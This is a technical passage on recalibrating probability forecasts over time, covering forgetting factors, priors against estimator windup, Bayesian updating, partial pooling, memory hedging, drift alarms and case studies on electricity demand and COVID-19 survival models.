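Software often shrinks the slope toward 0 instead of 1. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) recalibrates weekly forecasts about the Nasdaq-100 share index from as few as 26 known outcomes, and for one of its models it adds an L2 penalty with C = 1. In scikit-learn, the Python library that uses this notation, that penalty pulls the slope toward 0, and a slope of 0 would make every forecast the same. If a calibrated forecaster's predictions were all 45% or 55%, 26 outcomes would provide only 0.26 units of information about the slope, compared with 1 from the penalty, and the fitted slope would be about 0.2. Shrinking toward 1 requires entering the raw logit with a fixed coefficient of 1 and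 penalising only the departure from it.

The prior should also include any change the user already knows about. Cardoso, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease*, recalibrated a model that identifies MODY, a rare inherited form of diabetes. The model had been fitted to 177 patients with MODY and 278 with type 1 diabetes. In the population sample only 7 of 1,171 patients had MODY, and this difference in base rate alone calls for an intercept of about −4.7. Cardoso and colleagues centred their priors for the intercept and slope on 0 and 1, but gave both a standard deviation of 10, so the priors had almost no effect. The estimated intercept was −4.39. By a rough calculation that treats all patients alike, an intercept prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have given an estimate of about −2.9 and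 an average forecast of 3.4% instead of 0.6%. A tight prior around −4.7 would have been reasonable.

The slope was 0.96, but with only 7 cases the 95% interval ran from 0.49 to 1.54. Refitting the whole model to the same patients gave much less stable estimates. The coefficient for sex rose from 1.35 to 4.75, with an interval from 1.33 to 10.22.

### How plain forgetting erases the prior

With plain forgetting, the prior fades like any other starting value. At λ = 0.98, its weight falls 57-fold in 200 outcomes. This does no harm while new outcomes supply information as fast as the old information fades, but it becomes a problem when the outcomes carry no information about one of the parameters.

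Suppose an updater has settled after a long run of calibrated forecasts, half at 30% and half at 70%, so that the information about the slope in H is 7.5. The base forecaster then gives 50% for the next 200 questions. The logit of 50% is zero, so these outcomes add no information about the slope, and forgetting reduces the total to 0.13. The estimated slope stays at 1, but the data now barely constrain it.

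The next forecast is 90%, and the event does not happen. Before the run of 50% forecasts, this failure would have lowered the slope to 0.75 and turned the next raw 90% into 83%. Now it lowers the slope to −2.5 and turns the next raw 90% into 0.4%.

The slope moved 14 times as far as it would have before the information was lost. A failed 55% forecast would have moved it 53 times as far, because such a forecast adds little information of its own. The multiplier cannot exceed 57, the factor by which the information fell.

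Control engineers call this covariance windup or estimator windup, because the covariance of the estimates is the inverse of H. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) notes that parts of the covariance can grow without bound. *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation* (2020) explains that plain forgetting behaves well under a condition called persistent excitation. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) defines the condition as requiring that, for some window length, every stretch of data of that length carries at least a fixed amount of information about every combination of the parameters. A recalibration map meets the condition only if the forecasts keep varying. A long run of 2% forecasts violates it, because identical forecasts can determine only one combination of intercept and slope.

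### Feeding the prior back

The cure is to return to the prior at each step what forgetting takes from it. For a bin with prior counts n₀ and k₀, the updates become

n ← λn + (1 − λ)n₀ + 1

k ← λk + (1 − λ)k₀ + y

Suppose the memory is 20 outcomes (λ = 0.95) and the prior for the 70% bin is 14 hits in 20. If events in the bin have lately happened 85% of the time, the remembered outcomes contribute 17 hits in 20. Together these make 31 hits in 40, so the corrected probability is 77.5%. Another hit raises it to 77.9%, and a miss lowers it to 75.4%.

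The prior also makes it safe to forget by calendar time when no outcomes arrive for a while. If a one-month half-life replaces λ, the corrected probability returns to 70.2% after six months without an outcome, and the next outcome gets only about 5% of the weight in the estimate.

The same idea for the second-order update, with H₀ for the information in the prior, is

H ← λH + (1 − λ)H₀ + q(1 − q) × vv′

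In recursive least squares, this method is called exponential resetting. If no informative data arrive, H returns to H₀ instead of to zero, as Lai and Bernstein explain. *Adaptive Real-Time Numerical Differentiation with Variable-Rate Forgetting and Exponential Resetting* (Verma, Lai and Bernstein, 2023) uses it to keep the covariance bounded while estimating rates of change from noisy sensor readings. In the example with 200 forecasts of 50%, a prior worth 50 outcomes (half at 30% and half at 70%) would have kept the information about the slope at 7.7. The failed 90% forecast would then have lowered the slope to 0.76, and the next raw 90% forecast would have become 84%.

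Exponential resetting restores only the certainty of the estimate. If the slope stood at 0.6 when the informative forecasts stopped, it would stay at 0.6. To pull the estimates back as well, the updater adds a term to the step. With θ for the pair (intercept, slope) and θ₀ for (0, 1), the step is

θ ← θ + H⁻¹ × [(y − q)v + (1 − λ)H₀(θ₀ − θ)]

When only the prior is left in H, each outcome closes a share 1 − λ of the gap to θ₀.

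A permanent prior keeps biasing the estimate if the prior is wrong. If events in the 70% bin actually happen 85% of the time, the estimate in the example stays near 77.5% however many outcomes arrive. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for a memory of 20, with and without the prior of 14 in 20.

| True frequency in the 70% bin | No prior | Prior of 14 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.3 | 3.7 |
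| 75% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 8.0 |

The prior helps until the forecaster is about 11 points off. The best prior strength, n₀, depends on how far off the forecaster typically is. Ignoring lag error, the best n₀ is about s/(2τ²) for any memory length, where τ is that typical distance and s is the noise variance of one outcome. For forecasts of 70%, n₀ is about 10 if the forecaster is typically 10 points off, 42 if 5 points off, and 117 if 3 points off.

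If the forecaster has a lasting bias, its own long-run record is a better target for shrinkage. A second, slower updater with a memory of, for example, 1,000 outcomes can supply the prior for the fast one. If the slower updater estimates the long-run frequency in the bin at 82%, the estimate in the example becomes 83.5% instead of 77.5%.

### Bayesian recalibration with and without drift

A prior can also limit the harm an updater does, and Feng and colleagues set its strength for that purpose. Their method, Bayesian logistic regression (BLR), starts from a Gaussian prior centred on a map fitted to a small initial data set, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each outcome. It assumes that the right intercept and slope stay constant, so it does not discount old outcomes.

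The variant for drift, MarBLR, assumes that the right map jumps by a random amount with probability α at each step. A jump multiplies the covariance by 1 + δ², which is the same as applying a forgetting factor of 1/(1 + δ²) once. MarBLR keeps one estimate for a jump and one for no jump, and weights them by how well each predicted the outcome. After T outcomes there are 2ᵀ possible jump histories, so the method merges them into a few Gaussian distributions as it goes. Because each jump multiplies the covariance, a long run of uninformative forecasts can still cause windup.

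Feng and colleagues measure two kinds of failure, named after the two errors in hypothesis testing. Type I regret is the average increase in log loss compared with leaving the original model unchanged. Type II regret is the average increase compared with the best sequence of maps in hindsight, where the map may change only at specified times. An updater that never changes the model has no Type I regret but can have high Type II regret.

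They prove upper limits on both that hold for any sequence of outcomes. For BLR with d parameters and T outcomes, the total Type I regret is at most

(d/2) × log(1 + cR²TV/d)

where V is the sum of the prior variances, R² limits the size of the inputs and c limits the curvature of the log loss, which never exceeds 1/4. For an intercept and slope with prior standard deviations of 0.3 and forecasts split between 30% and 70%, the limit is 3.2 over 1,000 forecasts and 5.4 over 10,000. Per forecast it falls from 0.003 to 0.0005. An updater with w = 0.02 adds about 0.01 per forecast indefinitely when nothing changes. Narrowing the prior lowers the limit further, to zero in the extreme.

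MarBLR's limit has a second term because it also searches for changes. With a 1% chance of a jump per outcome and jumps about a third as large as the prior's spread, that term is 0.0075 per forecast over 1,000 forecasts and 0.025 over 10,000, so it does not vanish with more data. These are worst-case limits, and regret is typically lower. In return, MarBLR has a better limit on Type II regret when the right map changes. BLR's limit includes the squared distance between the best single map and the best map for each period, which more data does not remove.

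Feng and colleagues widened each prior as far as they could while keeping the Type I limit within 5% of the original model's log loss, or 10% for maps with many parameters. They then simulated 500 patients arriving one at a time, with 50 runs per setting. The comparison included a logistic regression refitted to all past outcomes without a prior.

The study on real data used 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system between 2012 and 2020. The model predicted a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which was made in 2,756 of the admissions. The study trained the model on the first 2,500 admissions, used the next 1,000 to set the prior, and updated the map after every ten admissions. The table gives the average log loss.

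| Setting | Never update | Refit without prior | BLR | MarBLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, intercept and slope, repeated shifts | 0.580 | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.555 |
| Simulation, 12 parameters, one shift at the start | 0.661 | 0.563 | 0.553 | 0.554 |
| Simulation, 12 parameters, cyclical change | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.509 | 0.510 |
| Simulation, 12 parameters, repeated shifts | 0.588 | 0.535 | 0.532 | 0.532 |
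| COPD, intercept and slope | 0.099 | – | 0.082 | 0.079 |

Most of the gain came from updating at all. BLR also beat the refit without a prior, by 0.002 with two parameters and by up to 0.010 with twelve. We would expect the larger gain with twelve, because each estimated parameter adds error and a prior helps most when there are many to estimate.

BLR and MarBLR performed almost equally in every simulation. Feng and colleagues explain that BLR has more bias because it assumes a constant map, while MarBLR reacts more to noise. The streams were also only 500 patients long, so even a method that never forgets cannot be using very old outcomes, and forgetting has little to remove.

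MarBLR was clearly better calibrated on the COPD stream, which was about 200 times as long and had falling diagnosis rates. Its estimated calibration index was 0.45, compared with 0.69 for BLR and 1.53 for the original model. The index measures the gap between the forecasts and a fitted calibration curve, and is 0 for perfect calibration. Feng and colleagues consider BLR sufficient in most cases, since it has fewer settings to choose and runs in standard software. That advice is sound for a few hundred outcomes, but the COPD result favours forgetting when the intercept and slope have to follow a frozen model over years.

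The guarantees cover only the average over the whole period. In the simulations, the updated forecasts were briefly worse than the original ones early on, when there were few outcomes.

### Partial pooling

A forecaster's miscalibration usually varies by topic, horizon or patient group. A single map misses these differences, but using a separate map for each group leaves less data to fit each one. In the first simulation by Feng and colleagues, group A made up 20% of the patients and group B 80%. BLR with a single map had a calibration index of 0.66 in group A and 0.20 in group B. With separate terms for each group in the map, the index improved to 0.47 in A but worsened to 0.27 in B, and the overall log loss rose from 0.556 to 0.557.

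Partial pooling uses the estimate from all groups together as the prior for each group. For a group with n outcomes, the group's own estimate gets a weight of n/(n + n₀) and the pooled estimate gets the rest. The spread between the groups determines n₀. Suppose ten topics have 50 effective outcomes each, all forecast at 70%, and their separately estimated intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.40. Chance alone would produce 0.31, so the variance due to real differences is 0.16 − 0.095 = 0.065. That gives n₀ = 1/(0.21 × 0.065), or about 73, and each topic's own estimate gets a weight of 50/123, or 41%. If the estimates varied no more than expected by chance, that weight would be zero and all topics would share one calibration map.

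With forgetting, the updater shrinks each group's estimate toward the current pooled estimate at every step, instead of toward a fixed prior. A topic without recent outcomes then returns to the general correction. Horizons are ordered, so the prior for 30-day forecasts can also draw on the estimates for 7-day and 90-day forecasts. However, outcomes for the same question at several horizons are not independent, so they should count as fewer observations than the same number of independent outcomes.

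Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested partial pooling on 4,974 resolved questions from nine sources, including prediction markets, forecasting crowds and economic data series. They combined each source's own forecast with those of four language models and replayed the questions in time order, using only outcomes already known at each date. They applied the same pooling rule, with n₀ = 50, to the forecasters' weights in the combination instead of to an intercept and slope. By the end, the prediction market Polymarket's own weights had a 97% share, based on 1,904 questions, while Wikipedia's had 55%, based on 61.

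Partial pooling lowered the Brier score from 0.0743, with one set of weights for all sources, to 0.0732, a gain of 0.0011 (95% interval 0.0003 to 0.0019). Tiwari and colleagues did not report results with separate weights for each source, so the comparison supports letting weights differ between sources but does not show how much the pooling itself contributed. More flexible methods were not detectably better.

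*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) applies this idea to a recalibration map for a language-model forecaster. The map has one intercept and one slope for all nine question sources, plus an offset for each source and a penalty on the squared offsets. When added to a summed log loss, the penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior worth about ten outcomes at a probability of 70%, much weaker than the prior worth 50 outcomes that Tiwari and colleagues used. Murphy found the model overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, an economic database. An offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so correcting a source's overconfidence on both sides of 50% would require a separate slope for each source, shrunk in the same way.

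### When a new version replaces the base forecaster

Companies replace their language models often, and a map fitted to one version may be wrong for the next. The old record is still somewhat useful if successive versions make similar mistakes. Suppose the intercept a forecaster needs typically changes by u from one version to the next. The variance of the old estimate then grows by u² at the switch, so the information in it falls from H to 1/(1/H + u²). The table shows how many outcomes the old record is worth after the switch, for forecasts of 70%.

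| Outcomes in the old record | u = 0.1 | u = 0.3 | u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 141 | 42 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 323 | 50 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 455 | 53 | 13 |

A long record is little more useful than a short one unless versions are very similar. At the switch, the updater can keep its intercept, reduce H to the new value and continue. If past versions needed corrections in different directions, the average correction over versions is a better starting point than the most recent correction, and versions can be pooled like any other set of groups.

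Research on language-model forecasters suggests that u can be large, particularly for the slope. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used a slope of √3, about 1.73, from earlier work that assumed language models hedge toward 50%. That slope turns 80% into 92%, and it worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), the best-fitting map on a question set called FutureX had a slope of 0.38 and an intercept of −0.41, which turns 80% into 53%. Part of the gap comes from differences in prompts, search tools and questions as well as language models. But applying the first slope to the second system would have made its overconfidence much worse.

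The need for a correction can also disappear. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, Murphy's map raised the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), by 0.98 points when the forecaster saw the market price and by 1.80 when it did not. The map gave no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fitting a map to each model separately has a better record. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) compared raw forecasts with forecasts corrected by a fitted intercept and slope:

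| Model | Brier score, raw | Brier score, recalibrated | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.034 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.119 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.111 | 0.079 |

A change of questions seems to matter less than a change of model. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* found that its forecasters were too confident that events would happen, and corrected this with a simple rule that shrinks forecasts on the "yes" side. The rule was tuned on one question set and applied unchanged to FutureX, where it had a Brier score of 0.2006. An intercept and slope fitted to FutureX itself scored 0.2069 on held-out questions, and 0.2033 even on the questions used to fit them. The rule did better partly because of its shape, which a straight line on the logit scale cannot match. Still,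 its success on new questions suggests that the bias came from the model, and that a record from other topics is worth keeping as long as the model stays the same.

Rerunning the new version on resolved questions would provide a track record immediately, but the new model may have learned the answers in training. Tiwari and colleagues accepted a model's forecast only if its knowledge cutoff was at least 31 days before the forecast date, and they acknowledge that this cannot rule out leaks. Each new version usually has a later cutoff, so fewer old questions qualify. Their system returned the raw forecast until 150 outcomes had resolved. A prior centered on an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 has a similar effect without the abrupt switch.

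The intercept can sometimes be estimated without any outcomes from the new version. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* shifts a model's forecasts so that their average logit matches the logit of the event's long-run frequency since 1990. If the new version's forecasts have an average logit of 0.4 and the event happens 55% of the time, a logit of 0.2, the intercept is −0.2. This works for a question that recurs every week but is risky for a mixed set of questions, where a higher average forecast may reflect likelier events.

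If the old version remains available, the updater can switch gradually to the new one by giving the map the logits of both versions and using a prior that gives the new version a coefficient of 0. Feng and colleagues did this in the COPD study with the original model and a second one that they refitted to all past data as the stream progressed. BLR shifted weight to the refitted model as outcomes arrived, and the c-statistic rose from 0.904 to 0.924. The refitted model alone ranked patients equally well, but its log loss was 0.078, compared with 0.071 for the combination.

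The handover also protects against a bad new version. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues made the second model deteriorate suddenly after 100 patients. The combined forecasts got worse at first, then BLR reduced the failing model's coefficient. Over all 500 patients, the combined forecasts had an average log loss of 0.671, compared with 0.762 for the original model alone.

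## When the right memory is unknown or changes

The best memory length can change within days. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, the best memory for correcting forecasts of national electricity demand fell from about 1,000 days to 44, and after the lockdown it rose to more than 3,000. Nobody could have known these figures at the time, but an updater can run several memories at once and weight them by their past errors, set the forgetting factor from recent errors, or keep the map fixed until a test detects a change.

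### Several memories at once

Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, propose a method called MELO that runs sixteen memories in parallel. It starts from one or more base forecasters of a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and repeats four steps:

1. Each base forecaster issues its raw forecast.
2. Each memory turns the raw forecasts into a corrected one, using an intercept and one coefficient per raw forecast. It fits these by least squares to past outcomes, discounted with its own forgetting factor.
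3. MELO takes a weighted average of all the raw and corrected forecasts.
4. When the outcome arrives, each memory updates its coefficients and MELO updates the weights.

With a single base forecaster, each memory has only an intercept and a slope. For probabilities, each memory could use the second-order logistic update instead, and the other steps would stay the same.

The weights come from an existing rule called MLpol, which has no step size to tune. After each outcome, every raw or corrected forecast in the pool earns a credit:

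credit = 2 × (combined forecast − outcome) × (combined forecast − own forecast)

MLpol adds up each forecast's credits since the start. Forecasts with a negative total get no weight, and the others get weights in proportion to their totals. Suppose a slow memory forecasts 74% and has a weight of 60%, while a fast one forecasts 64% and has a weight of 40%. The combined forecast is then 70%. If the event doesn't happen, the fast memory gains 2 × 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.084 and the slow memory loses 0.056. If it happens, the fast memory loses 0.036 and the slow memory gains 0.024. On average, the fast memory gains credit if such events happen less than 70% of the time.

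A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts in it, so if all the raw forecasts are too high after a lockdown, no weighting can remove the error. A memory's intercept can remove it by shifting the forecasts down. The raw forecasts stay in the pool as a fallback for periods when corrections only add noise.

Fifteen of the memories range from 20 to 5,000 outcomes, each about 1.5 times as long as the one before, and the sixteenth is unlimited. Every length in that range is within a factor of about 1.2 of a memory in the grid, a mismatch that raises the mean squared error by at most 2% under the formula for random steps. With nine memories, each twice as long as the one before, the increase would be at most about 6%.

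### Path length and the best memory

Path length is the total distance the ideal correction moves over the stream. If the correction is a single number, a jump of 10 percentage points adds 0.1 to the path length, and so does the same change spread over 1,000 small steps. Five swings of 10 points up and back down add 1.0, even though the correction ends where it began.

Wang and colleagues compare a memory of length h with any sequence of corrections that shifts over time, including the best one in hindsight. Over T outcomes, the memory's total squared error exceeds that of the sequence by at most about

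C₁dT/h + C₂hP

where d is the number of coefficients, P is the path length of the sequence, and C₁ and C₂ depend on how large the forecasts, outcomes and coefficients can get. The term with dT/h covers the noise error, and the term with hP covers the lag error. Their sum is lowest at

h = √(C₁dT / (C₂P))

so four times as much movement halves the best memory.

MELO can be run without knowing P. Its total squared error exceeds the smaller of two benchmarks by at most an overhead proportional to √(NT), where N is the number of forecasts in the pool. The first benchmark is the error of the best raw forecaster. The second is the error of the best shifting correction plus the lowest value of C₁dT/h + C₂hP among the memories h in the grid. The overhead is smaller when several neighbouring memories predict about equally well. It falls by more than half if there are five of them in a pool of 23 forecasts.

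The bound is too loose to choose a memory with in practice. When the updater tracks a single frequency between 0 and 1, C₁ and C₂ are both 8, so the h that minimises the bound is √(T/P). For one jump of 10 points in 1,000 outcomes, this gives a memory of 100, not far from the 145 that minimises the actual error. For random steps of 0.5 points, the path length is about 4, so the formula gives 16, while the best memory is 91. The bound is also too large to be informative. With the jump, it allows an excess of 160 in total squared error, while a forecaster who always knew the true frequency, which is near 70%, would have a total of about 210.

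The proof also assumes that the coefficients stay within fixed limits. Forgetting alone does not ensure this, because uninformative forecasts cause windup. Wang and colleagues checked this on their French data, where the coefficients on the raw forecasts stayed small throughout.

### French electricity through the lockdown

Wang and colleagues trained seven base forecasters on French daily demand from 2012 to 2018 and then froze them. The seven were a regression, two tree ensembles, two neural networks, an additive model called GAM, and a rule that repeats yesterday's demand. The test ran day by day from January 2019 to mid-January 2021. The table gives the root-mean-square error in megawatts.

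| Method | Before lockdown (441 days) | Lockdown (56 days) | After lockdown (249 days) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single raw forecaster (GAM) | 947 | 3,201 | 1,076 | 1,298 |
| MLpol on raw forecasts only | 691 | 2,453 | 907 | 1,004 |
| Best single memory, chosen in hindsight | 658 | 1,168 | 585 | 688 |
| Best memory for each period, chosen in hindsight | 656 | 999 | 574 | 663 |
| MLpol on the sixteen memories only | 654 | 1,074 | 584 | 673 |
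| MELO (memories and raw forecasts) | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |

MELO's overall error was 34.7% lower than that of the weighted raw forecasts. The reduction was 9.8% before the lockdown, 55.7% during it and 36.1% afterwards. The overall difference was 348 MW, with a 95% interval of 186 to 528 MW from resampling the days in two-week blocks.

Most of this gain came from correcting the forecasts at all, rather than from weighting the memories well. Used alone, each of the fifteen memories that forget had an overall error between 688 and 751 MW, so even the worst had a quarter less error than the raw forecasts. MELO's error was 32 MW (5%) lower than the best single memory's, with an interval of −2.5 to 57 MW. Keeping the raw forecasts in the pool reduced the error by 17 MW. Both of these improvements are within the range of chance.

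The weights followed the change in conditions. During the lockdown, the memories together held 88% of the weight, and half of that was on memories shorter than 100 days. The five raw forecasters with the most elaborate models fell from 41% of the weight to 2%, while the rule that repeats yesterday's demand rose from 0.5% to 10%.

Wang and colleagues warn against reading the memory lengths in this test as days. Over two years, a memory of 5,000 days forgets almost nothing, yet it had an error of 730 MW, compared with 1,163 MW for a memory that never forgets. The difference must come mostly from a small amount of extra variance that MELO adds to each forgetting memory after every update, which has the same effect as assuming some additional drift. Their proofs do not cover this added variance.

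Wang and colleagues also tested MELO with only one of the seven raw forecasters, which is closer to how a calibration updater works. This reduced the error by 568 MW on average, from about 1,900. On two other data sets, station temperatures and food-delivery times, MELO with four base models improved by only 0.30% and 0.24%. Wang and colleagues attribute these small gains to the base models making nearly identical errors, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.43 for the French forecasters. The temperature test also covered only one month, which leaves little time for drift.

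Weighting memories is harder with yes-or-no outcomes because each outcome gives little evidence about which memory is better. Suppose a forecaster always forecasts 70%, nothing drifts, and the combined forecast follows a memory of 200 outcomes. Over 1,000 outcomes, a memory of 20 loses about 0.9 in credit on average, but chance alone moves its total by about 1.8. The weights will therefore often favour the wrong memory for a long time. Confusing neighbouring memories matters little because their errors are similar, but the risk of favouring a very short memory is a reason to leave such memories out of the grid.

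### Letting recent errors set the memory

An updater can also keep a single set of parameters and change its forgetting factor as errors arrive. Cai and de Lamare (2013), in *Low-Complexity Variable Forgetting Factor Techniques for RLS Algorithms in Interference Rejection Applications*, designed such a rule for wireless receivers. It multiplies the absolute sizes of each two successive errors and keeps a running average of the products, ρ. A second quantity, γ, smooths the square of ρ:

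γ ← δ₁γ + δ₂ρ²

λ = 1/(1 + γ), kept within set limits

Here δ₁ is slightly below 1 and δ₂ is small. Large errors raise γ and shorten the memory, and small errors lengthen it.

This works for a receiver because its errors are small unless the signal has changed. Yes-or-no outcomes, however, produce large errors even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A calibrated forecaster who says 50% has an average absolute error of 0.5, and one who says 90% has an average absolute error of 0.18. The memory is inversely proportional to about the fourth power of that error, so it would grow about 60-fold if the questions became easier and the forecasts moved from 50% to 90%, unless λ reached its limit. The rule can also react in the wrong direction. If events forecast at 70% begin to happen 80% of the time, the average absolute error falls from 0.42 to 0.38 and the memory lengthens by half, when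 it should shorten.

The forgetting factor of Verma and colleagues depends on an F-test, which compares the variance of the errors in a short recent window with the variance in a longer one. If the recent variance is not significantly larger, λ is 1 and the updater forgets nothing. Otherwise

λ = 1/(1 + ηg)

where g is the amount by which the test statistic exceeds its threshold and η is a setting. With η = 0.05 and g = 0.4, λ is 0.98. In quiet periods the updater then behaves like a plain average, which avoids the permanent noise error of a fixed λ.

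The test has the same weakness with yes-or-no outcomes. If events forecast at 70% begin to happen 60% of the time, the variance of the errors rises only from 0.21 to 0.24. If they happen 80% of the time, it falls to 0.16 and the test does not detect the change. A rule for probabilities should use the average signed error, which moves away from zero in both cases. Even then, a bias of 10 points takes about 85 outcomes to reach two standard errors.

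Older rules change λ in the direction that would have reduced the latest squared error. They avoid these problems because they respond to the forecast's actual loss, but Cai and de Lamare note that they need more computation. The user also has to choose a step size for λ.

Adaptive Kalman filters estimate the rate of drift, which sets the memory. Wang and colleagues tested three on the French data. VIKING estimates a single drift rate that can itself change over time. IMM runs five filters with different fixed drift rates and mixes them according to how well each explains recent outcomes. VBAKF estimates the drift and the noise in the outcomes together. Wang and colleagues tuned all three on 2018 data and used MLpol to combine them with the raw forecasts, as in MELO.

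| Method | Before lockdown | Lockdown | After lockdown | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELO | 623 | 1,086 | 579 | 656 |
| VIKING | 634 | 1,185 | 600 | 681 |
| IMM | 637 | 1,277 | 649 | 709 |
| VBAKF | 665 | 1,227 | 665 | 723 |

All three did far better than the raw forecasts alone, which had an error of 1,004 MW. MELO's overall advantage over each is larger than chance would explain, but its advantage during the 56 days of lockdown could be due to chance.

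IMM reacted quickly, raising the probability of the middle drift rate from 20% on 14 March to 53% on 17 March, the first day of the lockdown. It may have gained less than MELO because it passes only one mixed forecast to MLpol, while MELO passes sixteen. VBAKF treated part of the shock as noisier outcomes. A large error can mean that the level has moved, which calls for a shorter memory, or that the outcomes have become noisier, which calls for a longer one. This ambiguity is smaller for yes-or-no outcomes, because their probability determines their noise unless they come in clusters.

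### Waiting for an alarm

An updater can also keep its map fixed until there is strong evidence of miscalibration. In stable periods this adds no noise, and forecasts for similar cases stay the same. But it is hard to check often without raising false alarms. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that an ordinary test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes. With a 5% test on each new batch of outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 batches is 64%.

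Some tests remain valid under constant checking because they work like a bet against the forecaster. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and names an alternative probability before each outcome. The stake is then multiplied by the probability the bettor gave to what happened, divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. If the forecast is 70% and the bettor names 60%, the stake is multiplied by 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 if the event doesn't happen and by 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 if it does. If 70% is right, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bettor can't expect to profit. *Bet on Features* (2026) builds monitors for forecasters on this principle. By Ville's inequality, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 if the forecaster is calibrated. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

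If the true frequency is 60%, the stake reaches 20 after about 130 outcomes. If the frequency is 65% and the bettor names 65%, the stake takes about 520 outcomes to get there, so halving the miscalibration quadruples the wait. The bettor also has to pick the right direction, since naming 60% when the frequency has risen to 80% only loses money, so a monitor can split its stake between both directions.

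A long record of good calibration delays the alarm. After 500 calibrated outcomes, the bettor who names 60% has typically lost almost the whole stake. If the frequency then drops to 60%, the stake needs about 610 outcomes to reach 20, instead of 130. The CUSUM chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control, avoids this delay by not letting the accumulated evidence fall below its starting value. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies the chart to calibration, testing the forecasts against a version of them adjusted by two parameters that the user chooses in advance. But a chart with such a floor will eventually raise a false alarm, and its threshold only controls how rarely that happens.

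Farran's monitor, PITMonitor, combines many bets in a mixture, which preserves the limit on false alarms however long it runs. It also estimates when the change happened, so the updater can discard earlier outcomes. On three simulated kinds of drift, its detection rates were close to those of the best existing detectors, but it was much slower to detect drift that affected only part of the input range.

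Strict control of false alarms also means missing real drift. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on a robot's forecasts, with 20 simulated runs for each of three amounts of drift. The monitor raised an alarm in none of the runs with mild drift, 3 of the 20 with moderate drift and 9 of the 20 with strong drift. Under strong drift, the typical first alarm came at about step 143.

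The guarantee also depends on each outcome arriving before the next forecast. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that the product of bets is a valid test for forecasts one step ahead, but not for longer horizons, where successive forecasts overlap.

### An alarm for COVID-19 survival models

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) combined an alarm with recalibration in a New York hospital system. They fitted three models of 28-day survival to 7,346 COVID-19 patients admitted up to 23 April 2020: NOCOS (a custom regression), an ordinary logistic regression and XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees). They then followed 25,677 patients admitted over the next two years. Mortality fell from 23% in the early patients to 11% in the later ones, so the original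 models predicted far too many deaths.

After every 500 patients, a program computed the integrated calibration index over the most recent 2,000. The index is the average distance between the forecasts and a fitted calibration curve. If the index exceeded 0.03, the program updated the model using the same 2,000 patients. The table gives the index over all later patients.

| Updating method | NOCOS | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
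|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| Intercept | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Refit with the same predictors | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |
| Refit with predictors chosen again | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Dynamic Bayesian regression, no alarm | – | 0.024 | – |

Every method removed most of the miscalibration, and updating the intercept alone worked nearly as well as refitting. Levy and colleagues preferred recalibration because it needs fewer patients. They considered closed testing, which they note needs more data, but found a single updating method sufficient.

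The updates also improved decisions. Levy and colleagues measured net benefit, which weighs correctly flagged deaths against false alarms. Over a wide range of risk thresholds, the models without updating did worse than the better of two simple policies, treating everyone or treating no one, and the updated models mostly did better.

The results are weaker evidence about the alarm itself. The table doesn't include recalibrating at every check, and the dynamic Bayesian regression, which had no threshold, differs in other ways too. Levy and colleagues also chose the window and threshold using data up to November 2021, which included most of the patients in the table, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

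The threshold of 3 percentage points was high enough to avoid most false alarms, because at 11% mortality the death rate among 2,000 patients has a standard error of 0.7 points. But an error that stays at 2.5 points, nearly a quarter of the average risk, would never trigger an update.

A long window also slows the response to a jump. Suppose everyone's risk suddenly falls by 10 points. After 500 new patients, the average gap in the window is only 2.5 points, too small to trigger the alarm. After 1,000, the gap reaches 5 points and the program updates, but half of the window dates from before the jump, so the update removes only half of the error. After 1,500, the updated predictions are 5 points too high for the new patients and 5 points too low for the old ones. These errors partly cancel, so the average gap is 2.5 points and the alarm doesn't go off. The full correction comes after 2,000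 patients, plus the 28 days needed to learn each outcome. Discarding the outcomes from before the jump at the first alarm would have reduced the 2,000 patients to 1,000.

### Updating less often for the sake of stability

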